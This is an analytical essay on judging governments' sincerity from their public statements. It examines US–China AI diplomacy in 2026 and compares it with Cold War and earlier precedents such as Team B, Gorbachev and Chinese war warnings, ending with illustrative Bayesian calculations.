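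Both governments recorded the Lima agreement in their own readouts, but it legally binds neither. Negotiators usually settle such wording in advance, so matching readouts are weak evidence of sincerity. Instructions to the people who handle the weapons would be better evidence. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon had already committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for nuclear decisions. In December 2024, Congress added a policy to the annual defense law that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear orders. Beijing publishes very little about how its missile forces handle launch orders, so the Chinese side of the comparison is much harder to assess.

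Since then, both governments have avoided turning the principle into an international rule. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), reports that in 2025 every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on a UN General Assembly resolution about the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons. An international commission had recommended a binding agreement on human control over nuclear use, but the A Coruña text left it out. RSIS thinks nuclear-armed states don't want anyone to set conditions on how they use their arsenals. A government can object to such conditions and still intend to keep humans in charge, so these votes don't show that either leader was lying in Lima.

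Both leaders probably meant what they said, because neither has much reason to give a machine the power to start a nuclear war. For the same reason, the statement is weak evidence that they are willing to hold back, since a government racing to put AI into the rest of its armed forces could have agreed to it too. A promise of restraint on early-warning software would give a rival stronger evidence, because faster warning has military value and a racing government would find it harder to give up.

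## What each side reported from the Trump–Xi meetings of 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026: in Beijing on 14 and 15 May, in Washington on 24 September during Xi's state visit, and in Shenzhen on 19 November. Each time, both governments described the same conversations to several audiences. These accounts suit the consistency test unusually well because the speakers, subject and date are fixed, so a change in policy can't explain differences between two accounts of one meeting.

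If Washington and Beijing describe a meeting differently, they disagree about what happened or about what to publicize. The test of sincerity concerns only differences between what one government tells its own people and what it tells foreigners.

| Account | Beijing, May | Washington, September | Shenzhen, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House | No mention of AI | A "Super Intelligence" dialogue, an incident channel and a shared new name for AI | "Super Intelligence" in the title of a release about a Trump interview |
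| Beijing, in Chinese | No explicit mention of the technology rivalry | Human control, an AI dialogue and an incident channel | Human control, and Trump naming super intelligence as a field for cooperation |
| Beijing, in English | An AI dialogue, announced four days after the summit | The same dialogue and channel | Human control, with Trump's remark in only one of two versions |
| The leaders in public | Trump mentions shared safety standards | Trump would leave AI "exactly where it is"; Xi wants it "always under human control" | Trump accepts "minimum guardrails" but rejects robust regulation; Xi praises AI as an engine of growth |

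### Beijing: a dialogue that only one side announced

Expectations for AI were high before the May summit. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) called AI a major focus of the visit, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Bessent might lead official talks on it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, joined Trump's delegation at the last minute.

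The White House's May *Fact Sheet* (2026) did not mention AI. It announced that China would buy 200 Boeing aircraft and, each year, at least $17 billion of American farm products, and it reported common positions on Iran and North Korea. According to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, Trump's comments to reporters on Air Force One suggested that the leaders had discussed little about AI beyond working together on safety standards. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said there had been no discussion of chip export controls.

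On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two leaders had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). He was answering a question at a daily briefing, the lowest rank of government statement on Godwin and Miller's scale. He gave no date for the dialogue, and CSIS noted soon afterwards that Washington had issued no similar statement.

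At the time, an observer could have explained this omission in several ways. Beijing might have exaggerated a polite exchange. The White House might have thought the dialogue was unsettled, too dull for the workers and farmers the fact sheet addressed, or too soft for hawks in Congress. The fact sheet had room for the beef trade and the Strait of Hormuz, so space was not the reason.

Later events mostly ruled out the first explanation. On 21 July Reuters reported, citing several sources, that the two governments were planning AI talks for September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). These would be the first such talks under Trump. So Beijing's statement had been broadly accurate, and dismissing it in May as an invention would have been a mistake.

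By then, Chinese accounts also differed in emphasis. Guo had presented the dialogue as a shared duty of two leading AI powers. Asia Times (2026) reported that in July, Chinese state media and commentators were saying Washington had asked for talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. The two accounts are compatible, and commentators have much less authority than a ministry. But officials who believe their rival is negotiating out of weakness have less reason to offer it anything.

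### Washington: one dialogue with two names

Trump had begun to call AI "super intelligence", or SI, and used the name when he addressed the UN in September. On the morning of his talks with Xi, he posted that SI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added, "That is China's position also." Bloomberg took this to mean that he expected no moves towards guardrails, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

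Xi sounded different in public later that day. According to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026), he said the two countries had the ability and responsibility to manage AI for good and keep its development "always under human control". The article interpreted this as some openness to setting boundaries.

Trump's post is too vague to count as a contradiction, because it is unclear what he wanted to leave as it was. If he meant the pace of development, he had a point about China's position, since Chinese party texts don't call for a slowdown either. If he meant that China wanted no joint work on safety, Xi's own words contradicted him.

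Xi's message to Chinese readers was close to his public one. In Xinhua's Chinese-language readout, he also called for human control of AI, and proposed that the two governments continue their dialogue and work together to prevent misuse. He added, more sharply, that the two countries should each play to their strengths instead of guarding against each other, which was probably a complaint about American export controls. Beijing had already made that complaint to foreign governments many times, so it was not meant only for a home audience.

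On 26 September both governments published lists of results that nearly matched on AI. According to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to discuss risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) listed the same two things under the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

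Xinhua's Chinese list had the same eight points in the same order, so Beijing gave domestic and foreign audiences the same account on this subject. The business news outlet Caixin put the incident channel in its headline, where Chinese readers could easily see it.

These promises are small, but unlike most of what the two governments say about AI, they are specific enough to check. Neither list defines what counts as an incident, though Stan reports that in talks before the summit the United States proposed alerts for incidents that threatened national security. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough in the summit as a whole, but valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

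The two sides' accounts conflicted over whether they had agreed on a new name for AI. The White House said both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Asked about this the same day, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that China "attaches importance to the position of the U.S. side" and respected its choice of term, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). The spokesperson added that the parties could talk more "to seek consensus" as the technology developed, which suggests that they had not yet agreed on the term.

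The White House may have overstated what Xi said, or Xi may have made a courteous remark that the Americans took for agreement. Outsiders can't tell which. Both governments pass the consistency test, though that doesn't show which of their conflicting accounts is true. Trump's administration used the new term both at the UN and with its own public, while Beijing kept the old one in both English and Chinese.

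The dispute could matter in practice if officials read the names literally. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human ability, while Trump seems to use it for AI in general. A channel for "SI incidents" might exclude an accident with an ordinary chatbot that a channel for "AI incidents" would cover. The officials who run the channel will have to decide what it covers before they need to use it.

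A rival can also infer little about American restraint from the name, because the administration kept its goal of leading the world when it changed the term. On the White House web page for the September *Fact Sheet* (2026), the site menu listed "Lead the World in AI" among the president's top priorities. On the page for a November release, the same entry read "Lead the World in SI".

In a post on X quoted by Stan, Kratsios wrote that the United States was committed to talking about super intelligence, but that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He also rejected any "globalist scheme of control". This differs in emphasis from the fact sheet but does not contradict it, and it repeats what Kratsios had told foreign governments in New York and New Delhi. This was useful for Beijing to know because Chinese diplomats want global rules under the UN and might otherwise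 have hoped that the dialogue was a first step towards them.

Shared wording can also hide a disagreement. In May the White House agreed to a relationship based on "fairness and reciprocity", and the September lists built on that phrase. *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (Wang, 2026) reports that Foreign Minister Wang Yi then told Chinese journalists that fairness meant, among other things, "not pursuing unilateral absolute advantages". He was describing the whole relationship, not AI in particular, but an American administration whose AI plan opens with a race for "global dominance" is unlikely to define fairness that way. Both governments could repeat the phrase at home and abroad without agreeing on what it requires.

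### Shenzhen: guardrails in one account

In Shenzhen in November, Xi asked for more communication and coordination between the two countries to guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control. According to Xinhua's Chinese readout, Trump named super intelligence (*chaoji zhineng*), farm products and energy as fields in which the two countries should cooperate more. Xinhua had used the ordinary Chinese term for AI when it reported Trump's remarks in September, and it still used that term for Xi in November. The change in Trump's wording is consistent with Beijing's statement in September that the Americans could choose their own word.

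China published at least two English accounts of this meeting. A full version, the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), refers to the "security risks" of AI, while Xinhua's shorter report refers to "safety risks". The translators chose different words for *anquan*, which can mean either security or safety. The shorter report also leaves out Trump's remark about super intelligence.

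The same report also leaves out his words on farm products and energy, his praise for the strength of both countries and his congratulations on the summit. The editor was therefore cutting for length, which makes the omission less suspicious.

The two English versions differ at least as much on Taiwan as on AI, so their differences on AI are not unusual. In Chinese, Xi told the United States to *persist* in doing the right thing. The full English version has "keep doing the right thing", which gives Washington credit for its conduct so far. The shorter version removes that credit by leaving out "keep", and it also moves Taiwan from before trade to after AI.

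The biggest news about AI from Shenzhen came from Trump. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that he told NBC he and Xi had discussed SI and that "We think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails". Asked what "minimum" meant, he said they "didn't get into the definition".

There are good reasons not to call this an agreement. BigGo Finance is a news aggregator, and its story converts sums into yen, so Trump's words may have been translated into Japanese and back into English. Even if the quotations are accurate, they support less than the headline. Trump said the leaders had agreed that they both had "a strong interest" in the subject, and that both thought some guardrails were good, but he did not say they had agreed to set any.

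The Chinese accounts don't mention guardrails in either language. Beijing had been asking for human control of AI all year, and would have had good reason to publicize an American president's agreement to limits. The omission suggests that the leaders discussed guardrails only in general terms, if at all. Beijing may instead have avoided the word because it didn't want to be held to limits itself.

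On the same day, Trump told other leaders at the summit that he opposed "robust" regulation of AI. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) summarized his speech as a warning that regulation could hamper innovation. The interview and the speech are well suited to the test because Trump spoke about the same subject on the same day to both American viewers and foreign leaders.

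The two statements differ in emphasis but are consistent if minimum guardrails amount to less than robust regulation. Because Trump didn't define "minimum", almost any policy would satisfy both. He sounded more willing to accept limits when he spoke to Americans. People who use the consistency test usually look for the opposite, a government that urges restraint abroad while racing ahead at home. Trump may have been hiding some flexibility from foreign governments that wanted to write rules for American companies, or he may equally have been reassuring viewers who were worried about AI. The remark was not a slip, since he had already told Americans earlier in November that he didn't mind guardrails.

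The White House promoted a different interview from the same trip, which Trump gave to Fox News. Its *ICYMI* (2026) put "Super Intelligence" in its title next to China and Iran, and introduced the interview as "a message of American resurgence". If the administration had regarded the guardrails as an achievement, it might have featured them in that introduction.

On 16 November, three days before the meeting, Washington also announced its rule on Chinese companies' use of American chips housed abroad, according to BigGo Finance. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that chips and export controls were still in dispute when the leaders parted.

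The chip rule does not contradict what Trump said about guardrails, because it restrains Chinese companies, not American developers. It is harder to reconcile with the statement about cooperation on super intelligence that Xinhua attributed to him. But that statement is Beijing's paraphrase of his remarks in a private meeting, and a fair test of Washington's consistency has to use words that Washington published or Trump said in public.

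It is unclear whether the two governments held the AI exchange they had promised for November. None of the Chinese accounts of the Shenzhen meeting mentions the dialogue or the incident channel. The leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, but the readouts don't connect it with AI. Xi said that communication between the two countries' teams should "keep pace", which might suggest that officials had fallen behind the leaders, whether on AI or on other matters.

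The wording of the promise is open to interpretation. In English, both governments referred to the next "exchange". Beijing's Chinese text promised that the next *duihua*, or dialogue, would be held in November, which sounds more like a formal session. An American official could perhaps count the leaders' own conversation about super intelligence as an exchange, but a reader of the Chinese text would find that harder to accept.

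### Which gaps concern sincerity

The next table sorts the main gaps into those between the two governments and those within one government's messages. The last column gives the version that sounds more open to cooperation or limits.

| Gap | Where it lies | Kind | More restrained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| May: Beijing announced an AI dialogue and Washington did not | Between governments | Omission | Beijing's |
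| May: Trump mentioned safety standards to reporters, but the fact sheet left out AI | Within Washington | Omission | Trump's |
| September: Washington reported agreement on a new name and Beijing did not | Between governments | Contradiction | Neither |
| September: the fact sheet announced a dialogue and Kratsios stressed its limits | Within Washington | Emphasis | The fact sheet |
| September: an "exchange" in English was a "dialogue" in Chinese | Within Beijing | Wording | The Chinese, slightly |
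| November: Trump described guardrails that Beijing did not mention | Between governments | Omission | Trump's |
| November: Trump accepted guardrails on television and rejected robust regulation at the summit | Within Washington | Emphasis | The interview |
| November: "security risks" in one English version were "safety risks" in another | Within Beijing | Wording | Neither |

The two governments contradict each other outright only over a name. Washington's own messages vary more than Beijing's, but this probably reflects how the two governments work more than how honest they are. Trump posts online, gives interviews and talks to reporters on his plane, and his advisers add their own views. Xi speaks mostly through readouts that officials have edited, so Beijing has fewer chances to contradict itself, whatever its intentions.

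Summits also make it easy to be consistent. Officials can agree on sensitive wording in advance, as with the Lima statement, and leave out whatever they can't agree on. A government misleading its rival about AI would be more likely to reveal it in a budget or an order to a laboratory than in an account of a meeting its rival attended.

None of the published results required either government to change what its own AI developers do, so both could keep every promise and continue to race. The incident channel may in time produce better evidence of sincerity than the readouts have. Reporting a serious failure in one of its own models would embarrass a government and possibly help its rival, so a government that only wanted to look cooperative would be tempted to stay silent.

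## How well public words revealed intentions in earlier rivalries

Outsiders can't yet check what Trump and Xi intended when they spoke about AI in 2026, but they can check what leaders intended in some older rivalries, because archives have opened, officials have talked, or the leaders have acted. In the closest precedent, American analysts compared what the Soviet Union told foreigners about nuclear war with what it told its own officers, and reached opposite conclusions.

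### Team B and Soviet nuclear doctrine

In the 1970s, Soviet leaders publicly said they wanted "peaceful coexistence" with the West. General Secretary Leonid Brezhnev more than once called nuclear war "unwinnable" and "madness", according to Time's *Soviet nuclear strategy has aroused U.S. suspicions*. Meanwhile, Soviet officers were reading books and journals about how to fight and win such a war.

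In 1976 George Bush, then director of the CIA, let a group of outsiders led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes challenge the official intelligence estimates of Soviet strategy. The group, called Team B, acknowledged in its report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), that the organizers had deliberately picked people who took a darker view of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did, and that twelve weeks had not been enough time.

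Team B relied on the same assumption as step 4 of the argument for the consistency test. It argued that communist rulers could not tell their own side anything very different from what they meant without "disorienting their subjects and disorganizing their administrations", because citizens took the leadership's decisions as formal directives. When leaders privately told Westerners something different, they were presumably trying to influence foreign opinion. Team B complained that the official estimates treated Soviet doctrine like American campaign speeches.

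The 1976 Team B report concluded that peaceful coexistence was a strategy for weakening the West by political and economic means while Moscow built up its forces, and that Soviet leaders seemed to think they could fight and win a nuclear war. Richard Pipes, who led Team B, made the case publicly in a 1977 Commentary article, "Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War".

Raymond Garthoff, an American diplomat who had worked on the first strategic arms talks, answered in 1978 in the journal International Security. He drew on Military Thought, a restricted journal of the Soviet General Staff that the CIA had obtained and translated. Garthoff found senior officers telling one another that each side could destroy the other, no matter who struck first. He concluded that the Soviet leadership accepted mutual deterrence. In his view, writings about victory explained what the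 armed forces should do if deterrence failed.

So Pipes found that the home and foreign messages differed, while Garthoff found that they agreed. Secrecy doesn't fully explain the difference between their findings. The journal Garthoff used was closed to foreigners and therefore probably more candid than a published book, but Team B also used classified Soviet writings, and pointed out that those writings contained little about arms control.

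### Why similar texts led to opposite conclusions

The two men were partly answering different questions. A military manual explains how to fight a war, but not whether political leaders think the war would be worth starting. American officials gave Soviet readers similar material. In *Team B*, his own account from 1986, Pipes recalls a senior American official who thought anyone in his job who failed to plan for victory should lose it. A Soviet analyst using Team B's method could have concluded that Washington expected to win.

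Ideology also limited what Soviet officers could write. The party taught that socialism would eventually triumph, so an officer who wrote that nobody could win a nuclear war risked contradicting the party. Talk of victory was therefore weak evidence that the writer expected it. An admission that both sides would be destroyed was better evidence of what the writer believed, because it was awkward to make.

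Team B also explained away contrary evidence, so almost nothing Moscow said to foreigners could have convinced it that Moscow was sincere. It accepted that Soviet leaders had been cautious in crises, but attributed this to military weakness and expected the caution to fade. It accepted that Premier Nikita Khrushchev had seemed to recognize mutual deterrence in the early 1960s, but attributed this to American superiority at the time.

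Official analysts made the opposite mistake of assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans, which Team B called mirror-imaging. Garthoff later gave his own example in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a retrospective for the CIA. In 1960 American analysts expected the Soviet Union to deploy about 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, but it deployed 709. The analysts thought of Europe as a secondary theater, while Soviet planners faced NATO's nuclear forces nearby.

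### What Soviet officials said afterwards

Around the end of the Cold War, the American analyst John Hines interviewed former Soviet generals, military analysts and weapons makers. The interviews support Garthoff on the central question and Team B on several others. The table draws on *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995) and on *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009), which published the Pentagon study that resulted from the interviews.

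| Question | Team B's answer | What the interviews suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Did leaders think they could win a nuclear war? | Apparently yes | No. In 1968 a Defense Ministry study found that Moscow could not win even by striking first |
| Did preparing to fight rule out deterrence? | No, the two went together | No, the two went together |
| Did Moscow seek superiority? | Yes, as part of a drive for world dominance | Yes in numbers of missiles, largely from fear of falling behind |
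| Would it strike first if an attack seemed imminent? | Yes | It kept the option until 1980, but doubted that it would work |
| Why did it build so many weapons? | To fight and win | Largely because arms makers wanted to keep their factories running |

One general remembered a 1972 exercise in which Brezhnev heard that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens. When asked to push a button, Brezhnev trembled and wanted to know whether it was definitely an exercise. His reaction fits his public talk of nuclear war as madness much better than it fits a secret belief that he could win one.

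The former officials were old men with imperfect memories, and they had reason to make themselves look peaceful. Hines's thesis and the Pentagon study also use the same interviews, so they count as one source. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, was not entirely persuaded that arms makers had so much influence. But a document from the time supports what the officials said about Soviet fears. In a once-secret speech, described in History News Network's *The Soviet Side of the 1983 War Scare*, KGB head Yuri Andropov said that from 1981 the agency's main objective was not to miss enemy preparations for a nuclear strike. Team B had expected the Soviet threat to peak at about that time.

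Checking a government's words against what it builds can mislead when arms makers influence what gets built. Team B made this check and thought the size of the Soviet buildup confirmed the military writings. If Hines's witnesses are right, much of the buildup was not a reliable guide to the leadership's intentions. Design bureaus delivered weapons the armed forces had not asked for, and the industry warned of unemployment when some officials proposed cutting the number of missiles. An observer who infers Chinese or American intentions from the number of data centers could make the same mistake, since companies and local officials have their own reasons to build them.

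Pipes and Garthoff both have defenders. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported that Team B had made some valid criticisms, especially on technical questions, but represented only one segment of opinion. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprinted parts of Team B's report and argued that American analysts still make the errors it identified. Garthoff, who had taken part in the dispute, wrote in his retrospective that virtually all of Team B's criticisms had proved wrong. The table suggests that this is an overstatement.

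Misreading the texts may have had its own consequences. A member of Team B told WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster, that a panel under President Jimmy Carter had also concluded that Moscow was preparing to fight a nuclear war, and that Carter issued a new nuclear directive, PD-59, on that basis. According to Hines, Soviet leaders saw PD-59 as a plan to kill them in a surprise strike.

On the narrow question of whether nuclear war was winnable, what the Soviet Union told foreign audiences was closer to its leaders' beliefs than many of its military writings were. The leaders' fear was sincere, but it did not restrain them. They kept adding missiles throughout the 1970s because they feared the United States and because their own industry wanted the orders.

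### Gorbachev, the favorable case

Mikhail Gorbachev gave party members and foreigners much the same message. In February 1986 he told a party congress that in military affairs the Soviet Union would "give nobody grounds for fears, even imagined ones, about their security". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the USSR's "Defensive" Doctrine* (1988) quoted the promise and pointed out that earlier Soviet leaders had said similar things before crises such as Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. The objection was fair, because a leader planning another invasion could have made the same promise.

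Gorbachev's next statement was harder to fake. In June 1988 he told a party conference that the country had let itself be drawn into an arms race that hurt its own development. A leader who wanted to keep racing would have been foolish to say this to the people who ran the factories and ministries, because it helped those who wanted to cut the military budget. Notes that his aide Anatoly Chernyaev took at a Politburo meeting that November show Gorbachev arguing in private, too, that economic reform would fail if the army stayed as it was.

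On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the UN General Assembly that force could no longer be an instrument of foreign policy. He also announced that the Soviet Union would unilaterally cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops and 10,000 tanks within two years and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. The withdrawals were a strong signal because an army needs tanks close to the front to launch a surprise invasion, so withdrawing them would have hurt a government that planned to attack more than one that did not.

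American leaders came to believe Gorbachev at different times. President Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire in 1983, but when asked about the phrase in Moscow in May 1988, he said he had been talking about another time. The cuts Gorbachev announced in his UN speech six months later can't explain this change of mind. But Gorbachev had already signed a treaty to destroy a whole class of missiles and begun to withdraw from Afghanistan, so Reagan could judge him by his actions as well as his words.

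George Bush's administration was slower to trust Gorbachev, even after the UN speech. In January 1989 the national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, said that the Cold War was not over and that Gorbachev might be trying to divide the West. Many doubts faded only after the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell that autumn and Soviet troops stayed in their barracks. Gorbachev's words had been accurate for some time by then, but they had not been enough to convince the administration.

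Even Gorbachev was not restrained in everything. Blank (1991), in *SDI and Defensive Doctrine*, noted that Moscow had renounced a conventional offensive in Europe but was still modernizing its nuclear forces and running a large military space program. Moscow had also admitted that its radar station at Krasnoyarsk broke its arms control commitments. An observer who looked only at conventional forces would have missed these reasons to doubt Gorbachev's restraint. A government could likewise sincerely limit military uses of AI while continuing to train larger models.

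### Chinese warnings before the use of force

China's domestic media have been fairly informative about Beijing's willingness to fight. Godwin and Miller, whose ranking of Chinese sources appears above, found that China usually issued increasingly authoritative warnings before it used force.

In September 1962, during China's border dispute with India, the People's Daily told the Indian government not to say it had not been warned. China attacked on 20 October. On 25 December 1978 the paper gave Vietnam a similar warning in an editorial and added that China's forbearance had limits. Chinese troops crossed the border the following February. In both cases, foreign readers who knew which articles expressed the leadership's views had several weeks' notice.

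Godwin and Miller also studied warnings that did not lead to war, which matters because anyone who looks back from a war will always find threatening articles. During the American war in Vietnam, Beijing warned Washington against widening the conflict, but American ground troops never invaded the North, so nobody learned whether China would have carried out its threat. The wording may also have become less informative with use. In May 2019 the People's Daily used the phrase "don't say we didn't warn you" in a trade dispute over rare earth minerals, and China did not cut off exports that year.

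A rival may dismiss even an accurate warning. In the autumn of 1950, Premier Zhou Enlai warned in public, and then privately through the Indian ambassador, that China would not stand by if American troops advanced into North Korea. American officials thought Zhou was probably bluffing. China entered the war that October.

This record supports the use of authoritative domestic sources, but it doesn't carry over easily to AI. A government trying to deter an enemy wants its warning believed and its own people ready for war if the warning fails, so it has reason to say the same thing at home and abroad. A leader who backs down after such a warning may also face political punishment at home. A government that promises restraint on AI has no similar reason to prepare its people, and it may be making the promise to get its rival to slow down while it catches up.

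### What changed American minds over Berlin

The Berlin Crisis of 1958 to 1963, when the Soviet Union tried to force Western troops out of West Berlin, left enough records to measure how American leaders reacted to a rival's words and actions. Katagiri and Min (2018) digitized more than 18,000 declassified documents for *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*. Private Soviet and East German messages came from State Department files, and public statements came from a CIA service that translated foreign broadcasts and press releases. White House papers recorded how determined American officials thought Moscow was. Katagiri and Min used statistical learning, in which software finds patterns in many texts, to turn these documents into weekly measures and test which signals came before a change in White House beliefs.

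Material actions influenced American beliefs much more than public or private statements did. Private messages had more influence than public ones and were more consistent with one another. One would expect the opposite if public statements were more believable because they make it harder for a leader to back down.

Katagiri and Min's explanation is that public statements were noisy. The translation service recorded more than 10,700 Soviet items about Berlin in those years, many of them meant for other audiences. Officials had little time to sort through them, and only 13 of the 172 National Security Council meetings between 1958 and Kennedy's death explicitly discussed Germany or Berlin. A private message was easier to interpret because it had one intended reader.

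In Farrell and Gibbons's model, a second audience can make a public message more believable, but only because the listeners know who is being addressed and what the speaker stands to lose. Katagiri and Min give an example from October 1973 in which the listeners misjudged who was being addressed. President Richard Nixon's administration put American forces on worldwide alert to show Moscow its resolve during the Arab–Israeli war. Many Soviet leaders concluded that the alert was meant to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal.

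The Berlin study doesn't directly evaluate the consistency test, because it did not compare what Moscow told its own people with what it told foreigners. It also measured whether Americans thought the Soviets would stand firm, and a reassuring message may work differently. Still, the study gives an observer good reason to include private diplomacy and to expect words to matter little when troops are moving.

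### What leaders and intelligence agencies notice

Two parts of the same government can also interpret the same signal differently. In *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Yarhi-Milo (2013) examined how officials judged an adversary's long-term intentions in the United States under Carter and in Reagan's second term, and in Britain before the Second World War. She reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials.

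She found that political leaders gave great weight to vivid evidence, especially their impressions from meeting the other side, even when such evidence was easy to produce. They sometimes ignored signals that required sacrifice or risk to send. Leaders who already distrusted the adversary tended to explain away reassuring actions as deception or a result of economic trouble. Intelligence agencies paid more attention to weapons because they had spent years collecting information about them. *The US Intelligence Community's Assessments of Soviet Intentions*, a chapter of her later book, reports that American estimates in the Carter years mostly counted Soviet forces and contained little about political aims. Team B had criticized American estimates on much the same grounds in 1976.

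If this pattern holds for AI, Trump's impression of Xi at a summit may influence him more than anything in a Chinese five-year plan, while his intelligence agencies concentrate on chips and data centers. Few leaders or intelligence analysts would compare speeches.

Yarhi-Milo deliberately left open whether the officials she studied were right about their adversaries. A change in a receiver's beliefs shows that a message was persuasive, not that the sender meant it. Reagan came to trust Gorbachev after meeting him, and later events largely proved him right. In September 1938 the British prime minister Neville Chamberlain met Adolf Hitler and wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed to be a man who could be relied upon to keep his word. Six months later Hitler broke the Munich agreement by occupying Prague. Officials can also disbelieve a sincere message, as the Americans did with Zhou's warning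 in 1950.

Hitler's own account of his peace speeches is unusually direct evidence about the consistency test. For years he had told both Germans and foreigners that he wanted peace. On 10 November 1938 he told a private meeting of German journalists that circumstances had forced him to talk this way, because Germany could not otherwise have rearmed. He also complained that many Germans had come to believe the speeches, and said the press now had to prepare them for the use of force. Misleading his own side had done the harm predicted in step 4, and he had accepted that harm for as long as he needed to rearm.

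## How far consistency should change a rival's beliefs

Hitler and Gorbachev each gave home and foreign audiences much the same message of peace, but only Gorbachev largely meant it. Since honest and dishonest governments can both send matching messages, an observer needs to know how much more often the honest ones do. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the chance that a restrained government would produce the evidence by the chance that a racing government would.

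### Putting numbers on a match

Suppose an observer initially sees a 30% chance that a rival government is restrained, and that a restrained government sends matching messages of restraint at home and abroad half the time, while a racing government does so a fifth of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5. These figures are illustrative. Nobody has a large sample of governments whose real intentions on AI are known, so a real observer would have to guess the rates from theory and a few historical cases.

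The calculation is easiest to follow with 100 imaginary governments, 30 restrained and 70 racing. Fifteen of the restrained governments send matching messages, and so do 14 of the racing ones. An observer who sees a match is therefore looking at one of 29 governments, 15 of which are restrained, so the belief should rise to about 52%. The general rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

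Here the odds start at 30 to 70, and multiplying by 2.5 makes them 75 to 70.

If no match appears, the government is one of the other 71. Only 15 of those are restrained, so the observer's belief that this one is restrained falls to about 21%. Averaged over all 100 governments, the belief is still 30%, so the observer can't expect the test to be reassuring.

Whether 52% is enough depends on what the observer's government is considering. Suppose it would gain 1 unit by slowing its own AI program if the rival is restrained, and lose 3 if the rival is racing. It should then slow down only if the chance of restraint is above 75%, and moving from 30% to above 75% requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of more than 7. With a smaller step, such as opening technical talks, it might gain 1 if the rival is restrained and lose only 0.5 if the rival is racing. That step is worth taking once the chance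 of restraint is above a third, so even weak evidence could justify it.

A second match with the same ratio would raise the belief from 52% to 73% only if it were independent of the first, which it seldom would be. A government that has decided to fake restraint will probably do so in speech after speech, so after the first two or three, the next adds almost no evidence.

### What weakens the evidence

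The next table keeps the starting belief at 30% and changes how often each kind of government sends matching messages of restraint. All the rates are invented.

| Situation | Restrained governments that send a match | Racing governments that send a match | Belief after a match | Belief without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 50% | 20% | 52% | 21% |
| Racing governments learn to imitate | 50% | 40% | 35% | 26% |
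| Restrained governments learn about the test too | 80% | 40% | 46% | 13% |
| The message is vague | 90% | 85% | 31% | 22% |
| The message is a specific order to officials | 40% | 5% | 77% | 21% |

The test gets weaker when governments know about it. If Beijing learned that American analysts were comparing its speeches in Geneva with its party journals, it could put a few paragraphs about AI risk in the journals. Washington could do the same with a speech to American voters. In the second row, racing governments do this twice as often as before, and a match raises the belief by only 5 percentage points instead of 22.

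But restrained governments can also learn about the test, and they have more reason to pass it. In the third row, a match is again fairly informative, and a mismatch counts against a government more than in any other row, because a restrained government that knew about the test would usually have made its statements match. So the test can still work when governments know about it, but not if faking a match is as easy as producing an honest one.

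Vague messages are the easiest to fake, so saying something as broad as Xi's call for human control of AI both at home and abroad moves a rival's belief by only about one point. A specific message is also easy to fake if the home audience doesn't care about it, because a government racing to develop AI loses nothing by sending it.

Known hawks risk less at home than doves do when they seek a reconciliation, so they can more easily fake a match between what they say at home and abroad. According to a summary of Mattes and Weeks's experiments by the textbook website PoliSciData, hawks have this advantage whether the diplomacy succeeds or fails, so a hawk who plans to let talks fail could still start them at less political risk than a dove.

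### Sincere promises that nobody carries out

A leader can pass the test, be sincere, and still lead a country that joins an AI race. The political scientist Robert Putnam called this involuntary defection in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988). It happens when a leader breaks a promise because they can't get others at home to go along, whereas a leader who defects voluntarily could keep the promise but chooses to break it.

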